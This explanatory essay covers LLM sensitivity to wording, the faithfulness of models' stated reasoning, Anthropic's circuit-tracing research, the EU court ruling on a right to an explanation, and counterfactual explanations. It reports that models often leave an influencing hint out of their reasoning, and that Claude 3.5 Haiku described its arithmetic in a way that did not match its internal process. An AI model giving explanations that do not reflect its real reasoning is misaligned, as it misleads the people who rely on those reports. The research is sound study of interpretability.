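The models in both medical studies are well behind those that patients can use at the end of 2026. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) concludes that later models depend less on careful prompt wording than GPT-3 did, but that their output can still change with the phrasing, the requested format and the tools they have.

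On clear questions, recent models are often very consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral dilemmas in two wordings each. Each model gave the same verdict for both wordings on nine or ten of the dilemmas, but with so few dilemmas, the true rate of agreement could be some 20 points away. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), having a different model write the patients' messages changed the chatbots' average accuracy by only 0.8 points. As with the exam scores above, answers for individual patients could have changed without moving the average much.

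In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave matching answers to reworded questions about values roughly 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time.

The hardest recent test is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions are easy for people. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model has to get them right consistently across the variants and across repeated tries. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The highest score on that measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

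The drop from 97% to 86% reflects more than sensitivity to wording. A model that failed 3% of the time by chance would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The variants change objects and layout as well as words, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so everyday questions should produce fewer failures. The exam is better evidence that even the best models still fail unpredictably on easy tasks. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

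### Do the stated reasons mention what changed the answer?

Unlike a decision tree or an image classifier, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. In the rash example, the model writes "You should see a doctor" or "You can treat this at home" before it gives a reason, so the answer is part of its input when it writes the reason. The reason will probably fit whichever answer came first. For the first answer, the model might write that a spreading rash can be an allergic reaction, and for the second, that most rashes clear up without treatment. Both statements are reasonable, but neither mentions the extra space, which was the only difference between the messages.

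Models that write out their reasoning before answering avoid this problem, but two lines of reasoning can also be nearly tied, and the answer then depends on which one the model follows. Gourabathina and colleagues asked their models to think step by step but coded only the decisions, not the reasons.

Researchers get more direct evidence by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, from models whose reasoning can be inspected.

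| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in a third of the cases, while someone who also read the reasoning would have learned about it in 88%. This supports showing people the reasoning, but the 88% is probably too high because it is based on counting keywords. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which three other language models judge whether the reasoning depends on the hint. A model fails this test if it mentions the hint only to dismiss it and then gives the suggested answer anyway.

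A stray space is likely to do worse than a hint on either test. A model can cite a hint's content as evidence, but people rarely give spacing or capital letters as a reason, so a model trained on their writing has few examples to imitate. A written reason that did cite the space would also be of little use to a patient deciding whether to see a doctor.

A doctor can check whether a model's stated reason for its advice is medically sound without knowing how the model arrived at it. But if a patient asks why someone with the same rash got the opposite advice, a medical reason can't explain the difference, because the medical facts were the same and only the wording of the questions differed.

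Someone without access to the model's internals can find that contrast by sending both versions many times and comparing how often each piece of advice appears. If the edit moves the share from 50% to 57%, about the size of the average effect in the first medical study, detecting the change reliably takes roughly 800 runs of each version. Detecting the shift from 51% to 49% in the example takes about 10,000. A hospital could do this for a few suspected causes, such as typing errors or tone, but not for every way of typing a message.

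## Tracing the paths inside a language model

A hospital can find out by testing that typing errors change a language model's advice, but not what happens between the message and the answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can try to trace those steps. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two papers on a method for doing this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which internal features contributed to one output and how they affected each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

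### Too many chains to list

A path inside a language model is a chain of influences between internal features. Suppose 100 features are active in each of 10 layers, and each one influences every active feature in the next layer. With 100 choices at each layer, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, chains through all 10 layers. A computer that listed a billion chains per second would need more than 3,000 years to list them all.

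Researchers had already run into this problem in image networks. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied a network of 54 blocks, each of which adds its result to its own input. Information can go through a block or around it, which gives 2⁵⁴ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. Over 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks. Yet almost all of the training signal, which tells the network how to adjust its weights, came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When Veit and colleagues trained a network on short paths alone, its error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. But even after the unimportant paths are discarded, about 80 trillion remain, too many for anyone to read.

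Adding up the effects of all the chains is much easier than listing them. With 100 features per layer, there are 10,000 links between neighbouring layers, or 90,000 in the whole example. A program can work backwards from the output. To find a feature's total influence, it multiplies the strength of each outgoing link by the influence of the feature at the other end, then adds the results. This takes about 90,000 multiplications to cover all 10²⁰ chains.

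Ameisen and colleagues do this with a table A of link strengths. They ignore whether a link raises or lowers activity, and scale the links into each feature so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the table by itself gives A², which contains the total strength of all chains of two links, while A³ covers chains of three. The sum over all lengths has a short formula, where I is the identity matrix:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

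This gives each feature a single score for its influence on the output. The scores identify the important features, but a reader still needs to know what those features mean and how they fit together.

### From a prompt to a diagram

In the simplest example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

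To find out, the researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute that is easier to interpret. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP layers, whose units process each token separately. Because of superposition, a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million internal features, trained to reproduce the original layers' output with a penalty for active features. Each feature takes the model's activity at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

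The researchers then run the prompt and list the active features. On average, about 235 of the 30 million are active at each token. People label a feature by reading texts that activate it and looking at the words it makes more likely.

Next, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influences later ones. It keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values for this prompt. It also adds "error nodes", which supply whatever the substitute did not reproduce, so that the final output matches the model's exactly. The influence of one feature on another is now the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of the influences on it. For example, using invented numbers, if "Texas" receives 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −2 from everything else, its input is 5, and it becomes active if its threshold is below 5.

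Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program prunes from the graph the features and links that least influence the output. The researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand. One feature in the "Texas" group, for example, responds to law and government in the state. That detail doesn't matter for this prompt, so they group the feature with the others about Texas.

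In the finished diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activate "say Austin". The diagram also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a memorised shortcut at once.

### Switching features off

The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

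The swap is good evidence that the "Texas" step is real, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento" by itself. It also gives a counterfactual explanation based on an internal feature instead of an input. The model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because "Texas" was active and "California" was not.

Some successful tests are less informative than this. Because of how the experiments work, suppressing a feature almost certainly has the predicted effect on the features directly linked to it, so the useful evidence comes from effects further along the chain and on the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting features to zero often changed too little. They usually had to set them to a negative multiple of their original activity, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

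Researchers can also compare a graph with the model's own account of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has a different last digit but is about the same size. But when they asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learned to add in a separate process.

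### What pruning keeps and loses

By default, the program keeps the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the features and 0.2% of the links. The table shows the effect of different settings on a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation. Most of the nodes are features, but some are tokens or error nodes. Completeness, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

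| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can study 55 nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The hand-made diagrams leave out much more, including features that the model's answer depends on but that seem too obvious to mention, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

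Pruning works best when a few strong influences produce the answer, as in the Dallas example. It is less suited to explaining why a tiny edit changes an answer. In the example of the patient with a rash, a tiny shift between two nearly tied words reversed the advice. Such a shift could come from many weak influences that add up, as they do when an attacker alters a photograph. Pruning removes weak influences first, so two pruned graphs might look the same even though the answers differ.

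### Three prompts out of four

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs cover only a small part of the mechanism. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

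The graphs often fail because they don't show why attention selects a particular word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Likewise, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the graph is accurate but lacks the reason. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and added this information to the graphs.

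When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Graphs may therefore be least informative for the kind of messy typing that can change a model's answers.

Other answers depend on certain features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. A standard graph lists only active features, so it would omit these features when the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them.

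Other groups have worked on reducing the human effort. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic grouping method that covered all their cases. Since then, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has proposed a way to form and label the groups, and *ADAG* (2026) has used a language model to describe them. ADAG's developers tested it on questions about state capitals. Both methods build on public software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free program for making graphs of models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind later published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that displays the graphs.

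### Does a graph survive a paraphrase?

Each graph uses the attention patterns and errors from one prompt, so strictly speaking it explains only that prompt. Readers of the Dallas diagram will probably expect it to also apply to "Which city is the capital of the state that Dallas is in?" Whether it does depends partly on what counts as the same graph.

Individual features can be very specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even where a researcher would label both groups of features "say 'during'".

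Translation is a more demanding test than rewording. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found the same overall mechanism each time. Of the 27 features in the groups shared between languages, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 of those 20 fell below the pruning cut-off in at least one language. Someone comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore overestimate how much the model's activity had changed.

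Graphs for different prompts about the same concept also overlap in part. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for 100 prompts per concept and reports that they share a core of features but differ in peripheral ones. *Query Circuits* (2025) comes closer to testing paraphrases because it traces one question in several wordings, with at most 500 links per graph. For one question, 66 links appeared in every graph, including a graph averaged over 1,000 questions of the same type, which suggests a small common core.

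*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the parts of a model involved in rating texts, using a different method that combines many examples. In one case, the links found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by about 75%. As baselines, the links found from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65% to 70%, and randomly chosen links by under 5%. Rewording therefore changed the links no more than changing the examples did. However, combining examples may hide differences between single prompts.

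Different questions can also have overlapping graphs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, with one tracing method, graphs built from large parts of Google's Gemma-2 models shared 62% to 100% of their components between any two tasks, and two quite different tasks had identical graphs. In graphs built from single units, the overlap was at most 19%, except between two closely related tasks. High overlap between paraphrases is therefore informative only if unrelated questions overlap much less.

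These comparisons provide little evidence about cases where the new wording changes the answer. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied answers and graphs together by adding one word, such as "banana", to the end of a question. Adding a random word reduced Gemma-2-2B's share of correct answers from 24.4% to 15.7% when the model could write only one token. The effects were smaller and mostly not significant when models could answer freely.

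Shimgekar and colleagues built graphs for three small models and picked out "core" features, whose activity changed least when the added word varied, and "variant" features, whose activity changed most. On school science questions without an added word, the average core feature had about 4 times as much influence on the answer as the average variant feature. With a random word added, it had 1.9 times as much. The graphs also contained features for the added words, including one for "banana".

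This fits the idea that an irrelevant word draws influence away from the features that normally produce the answer, but the evidence is weak. Variant features become more active partly by definition, since the researchers chose them for responding to the added words. Influence was not a criterion, so the change in influence is stronger evidence, but it was small compared with the variation between features. On one set of exam questions, a random word lowered the influence of the variant features. The averages also combine questions whose answers changed with those whose answers stayed the same.

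Researchers can make an explanation more general by building it from several wordings of the same prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for the features that respond when a fact in the prompt changes, repeats the comparison with different phrasings, and keeps only the features that move in the same direction each time. This gives a better account of how the model handles the fact, but it leaves out the wording-dependent features needed to explain why a paraphrase got a different answer.

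### When the substitute takes a different route

A graph can also be wrong about the prompt it describes, because the substitute may not compute the answer the way the model does. Without the error nodes and fixed attention patterns, the largest substitute for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts that the model got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50% for this kind of substitute.

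More recently, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on its own set of prompts, so the two figures are not comparable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing each layer's output and replacing the whole model. A substitute may match each layer closely yet still fail to replace the model, because small errors build up from layer to layer.

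The error nodes remove the mismatch for one prompt by adding the missing amounts, but they do not correct the mechanism. To test the mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences then grew with every layer, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains. In another test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

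Another criticism is that the substitute's training favours the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this on a small logical network whose workings are known. The substitute gave the right outputs but replaced a computation of several steps with separate single steps. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if a differs from b and c differs from d. It might check the two pairs in one layer and combine the results in the next. A substitute can instead use features that detect particular combinations of all four inputs and write both the intermediate results and the final answer. Every layer's output is then correct, but the graph has no link from the intermediate results to the answer.

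The penalty for active features favors one feature that writes to several layers over a separate feature for each layer. It depends on the Euclidean length of everything a feature writes, taken together. A feature that writes equally to four layers has twice the length (√4) of a feature that writes to one, so its penalty is at most twice as large, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

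Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but value the shorter paths because they are easier to read. On one prompt, the average path had 2.3 links with the cross-layer substitute and 3.7 with a version whose features write to only one layer. In another example, where the model had to match Copenhagen with Denmark, the single-layer graph contained a chain of mutually reinforcing features for the two places, which disappeared in the cross-layer graph.

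In the Dallas example, the criticism makes the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" less certain than the route through "Texas". Training that favours shortcuts could create the direct link by skipping an intermediate step. Such training is unlikely to add a false "Texas" step, and the swap to California confirmed that step in the original model.

One way to avoid the problem is to trace the model's own units, as *ADAG* does. These units are harder to label than the features of a good substitute, although *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are really single units. Researchers who keep the substitute can build a second graph with single-layer features and look for steps that the first one lacks. They can then suppress those steps in the original model to see whether the answer changes.

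## A refused phone contract: what European law accepts as an explanation

People turned down by a computer usually learn only the result, while researchers who have a model's weights can switch off an internal feature and see the answer change. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. She tried to find out why, and the case eventually reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled on what counts as an explanation of such a decision.

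### What the company told her

The judgment calls the woman CK. The operator had relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in credit assessments.

CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

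Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then took the matter to Vienna's Administrative Court.

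That court saw clear signs that the explanation was also false. The information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, while the actual assessment had rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
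- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the rest. This would have come close to a full trace. The intervals could also have shown CK how close she was to a jump in her score. For example, if a score treats everyone aged 25 to 34 alike, it can change when someone turns 35. The judgment does not describe the model behind CK's score.

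### What the court required and what it rejected

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether CK could demand all this. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which varies in meaning across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch word means "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Spanish one stresses importance. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other.

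The judges reasoned that CK could not give her view of the decision or contest it unless she understood the reasons for it. They therefore concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Even when the calculation is complicated, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

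The judges rejected both "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A bank that sent an applicant only the 500 tests behind a forest's decision would therefore fail to meet its legal duty, as well as failing to explain the decision in practice. The word "mere" leaves room for a company to send the formula or the list of tests along with an explanation.

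The judges also suggested that, for an assessment like CK's, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation but broader, because it could also cover changes that would have made no difference. The judges didn't require such a statement, and it may not be enough by itself. If the lender truthfully tells Ben that he would have got the loan with 1,000 euros less debt, he still doesn't know that the lender also used his income. A cautious lender would also list the data it used.

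The two conflicting results further complicated CK's case. The judges held that if the company's actual rating of her differed from the score it sent her, it must explain the difference.

### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

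Counterfactuals look attractive to a company with secrets because each one reveals only a few numbers, but several together can reveal much more. Ben would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 10,000, or with 42,000 and 11,000. Both points lie on the lender's decision boundary. Two points determine a straight line, so anyone who knows that the boundary is straight can work out the entire rule from Ben's two explanations. For a linear rule with ten features, ten suitable points would be enough. If the boundary is curved, the same number of points reveals less of the rule.

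The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the case went back to Vienna for the court there to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticises this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* that the EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle.

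The authorities also objected to a proposal that would have treated some access requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than data protection. A company could have used it against someone like CK, since a person who asks why an operator refused her may mainly want a phone contract.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have moved away from both ideas. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described the article as a right, but added that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this text lets a company treat a request as excessive if the company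 demonstrates "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests purely to cause harm. A single request for the reasons behind a refusal probably would not count as excessive.

None of this is law yet, so the articles that the judges interpreted still apply in their old form. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a draft by two committees of the European Parliament that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. But *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Parliament as a whole had no position by late October, and that negotiations can't start without one.

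### The nearest application that would have succeeded

The idea of explaining automated decisions through counterfactuals is older than the judgment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the GDPR in mind. Let x be the applicant's data, f the classifier, y′ the outcome the applicant wanted, and d a measure of distance between two applications. The counterfactual is the x′ that makes

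d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = y′.

In words, it is the nearest application that would have succeeded. A program can search for it by trying to make a single sum as small as possible:

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the applicant. λ sets the balance between them. Ben's "grant" score is 2 points too low. Suppose the program may change only his debt, and each thousand euros he pays off closes the gap by 2 points. With λ = 1, the sum is smallest if he pays off 875 euros, which leaves him just short. With λ = 100, the amount rises to 998.75 euros. The program keeps raising λ until the remaining gap is negligible, and arrives at 1,000 euros.

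When both features can change, the answer depends on how the program measures distance.

| Measure of distance | Nearest successful application |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | owe 1,000 less |
| Straight-line distance | earn 400 more and owe 800 less |
| Largest single change | earn 667 more and owe 667 less |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by a typical spread | earn 2,000 more |

The last row assumes that incomes typically vary by 10,000 euros and debts by 2,000, so 2,000 euros of income counts as a smaller step than 1,000 euros of debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind because otherwise the result would change if someone recorded debts in cents. All four rows are true of the same lender and applicant, and the judges did not say how to choose among them.

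### Why the same search finds adversarial examples

The calculation above is almost the same as the one Szegedy and colleagues used to make a network label photographs as ostriches. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. For other cases, they derive upper limits on how far apart the two results can be, and check these limits on real data.

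*Semantics and explanation* treats this as a paradox, since people accept one result as an explanation and regard the other as a trick. It attributes the difference to what the changed quantities mean. Ben understands what "debt" means, but a pixel one step brighter means nothing to anybody. For a neural network that works from pixels, a satisfying counterfactual would have to refer to what the network represents in its inner layers. The experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku was a step in that direction.

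Meaningful features do not remove the problem, however. The lender's decision tree refused Carla, and the nearest successful application to hers is one in which she earns a euro less. This explanation is clear and correct, but it still resembles an adversarial example because a euro cannot affect whether she repays a loan.

An adversarial example is an input that the system gets wrong, while a counterfactual only has to get a different output. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) argues that the two are formally distinguished by this relation to the true label and by how far each may be from the original input. An attacker needs a change that nobody notices, but an applicant can use advice to pay off 5,000 euros of debt.

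In lending, the true label is whether the applicant would repay. If Carla would default on either income, the refusal was correct, and the counterfactual is an adversarial example because the extra euro leads the system to approve a bad loan. If she would repay on either income, the refusal was a mistake that the extra euro corrects. The lender can't tell which is true because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

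It is easier to check whether a suggested change is plausible and whether the applicant can make it. A search may return a 22-year-old who has held the same job for fifteen years, although no such person exists. It may also return a change that the applicant can't make, such as being younger. Designers have to rule out such results, for example by keeping the search close to real applications and holding constant the features that people can't change.

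Whether programs should rule out changes that a person cannot make depends on what the explanation is for. The data the expert listed in CK's case were date of birth, address and sex. Suppose the company had told her that it would have rated her creditworthy if she were a man. She could not have acted on this, but it would have given her excellent grounds for contesting the decision. A program that reports only what people can change would have left this out. The judges tied the right to an explanation to contesting decisions, and they did not limit their suggestion about different data to data a person can change.

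### Advice that changes, expires or misleads

Two nearly identical applicants can receive sensible but different advice. Dora and Emil each owe 5,000 euros and have been in their jobs for three years, so the lender's tree would approve either of them at an income of 30,000 euros or after five years in the job. Dora earns 25,100 euros and Emil 24,900. Suppose the lender counts a year in a job as equal to 2,500 euros of income. Dora needs 4,900 euros more income, which is less than the 5,000-euro equivalent of two more years in her job, so the program's advice is to earn more. Emil needs 5,100 euros more, so its advice to him is to stay in his job for two more years.

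Both inputs get the same label, but their explanations differ sharply, as with the heat map that moved from a truck to a cloud. This happens wherever an input is equally far from two parts of the decision boundary. Neural networks have many such places because their boundaries are bent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that small perturbations of an applicant's data could lead standard search programs to drastically different counterfactuals.

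Slack and colleagues also showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this. Many search programs start from the applicant's data and repeatedly take small steps that improve the sum, so they may stop at a nearby solution and miss a better one. They trained models for which the search gives ordinary results on unaltered data but finds a much easier route to approval after a slight, prearranged change to the data. An auditor who compares the advice given to different groups sees nothing wrong, while the lender can offer the easier route to a group it favours. In experiments with data on loans and violent crime, the changes advised for the favoured group were up to 20 times smaller.

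A lender can mislead people without a specially trained model by picking whichever true counterfactual suits it. The four answers to Ben show how much freedom a lender gets from the choice of distance measure alone. An authority could detect some of this by running its own searches on the model, and the GDPR gives it the power to demand the information it needs. CK could not have run such searches, and the score she received was apparently not the one behind the refusal.

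Advice can also become outdated when the lender changes its model. Suppose Ben pays off 1,000 euros, which brings his two scores level, and applies again. By then the lender has retrained its model on newer loans, and the "refuse" score is 2.1 times the debt instead of twice. Ben's debt of 10 gives 21 points for "refuse" against his 20 for "grant", so the lender refuses him again. The nearest successful application always lies on the boundary or just across it, so almost any shift of the boundary in the wrong direction turns it into a refusal.

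Retraining a neural network, even on the same data, can invalidate a counterfactual explanation. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed only the random starting weights or removed a single training example. Counterfactuals computed for one network often failed on the retrained one.

These findings are a stronger objection to advice than to explanations of past decisions. The judges referred to data that "would have led to a different result", and retraining can't make such a statement about the old model false. Ben would have got the loan in the spring with 1,000 euros less debt. He could be misled if he reads this as a promise about the autumn, as most people in his position probably would. The other two problems affect both advice and explanations, since Dora and Emil would get different accounts of the same rule even if nobody retrained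 the model.

### What steadier advice costs

The most direct way to keep advice from expiring is to look for a change that would still work if the model or the data turned out slightly different. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) have the program search for the smallest change that succeeds under the worst model within a stated range. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022) show that advice to make the smallest change is not robust to uncertainty about the applicant, and they use a similar method to find advice that is. It is easy to calculate how much more Ben would have to change to follow such advice.

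| What the advice has to withstand | Debt Ben must pay off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 euros |
| His income turns out to be 500 euros lower | 1,250 euros |
| Retraining raises the weight on debt by up to 10% | 1,910 euros |
| Both | 2,137 euros |

Full protection more than doubles the amount the lender asks him to pay off. If the weight stays the same or falls, he will have paid off at least 1,137 euros more than he needed to for the loan. People with little money may be unable to pay the larger sum, and for them the safer advice is worse than taking a risk on the smaller sum.

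Asking for a larger change is not a reliable way to make advice survive retraining, either, as Black and colleagues found. With the lender's two formulas, Ben's position improves with every euro he pays off, but a neural network's score can rise and then fall as an applicant moves further past the boundary. Their method instead looks for a successful application in a region where the score changes slowly, as measured by the local Lipschitz constant.

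Requiring advice to be plausible and practicable usually makes the recommended change larger. A rule that excludes some applications can only remove candidates from the search, so the nearest one left is never closer than before. If the lender forbids advice to earn less, Carla's counterfactual grows from a one-euro change in income to a change of just over 2,000 euros in debt. That seems acceptable, because the larger change would make her better able to repay. But it would be a poor answer if she wanted to contest the refusal, because it hides the fact that she would have been accepted had she earned one euro less, which she might reasonably complain about.

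The lender could give Carla both answers and tell Dora and Emil about both thresholds. Two or three counterfactuals fit in a letter, but the list grows quickly with a complicated model. In a tree fitted to real loan data, the median decision had 157 minimal sets of changes, so someone would again have to choose among them.

Another approach is to change the model so that good advice exists. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that robust advice was easier to provide when they trained classifiers to behave more like a weighted sum near each applicant and to rely more on features that people can change. A lender could lose some accuracy this way if features that people cannot change help to predict repayment.

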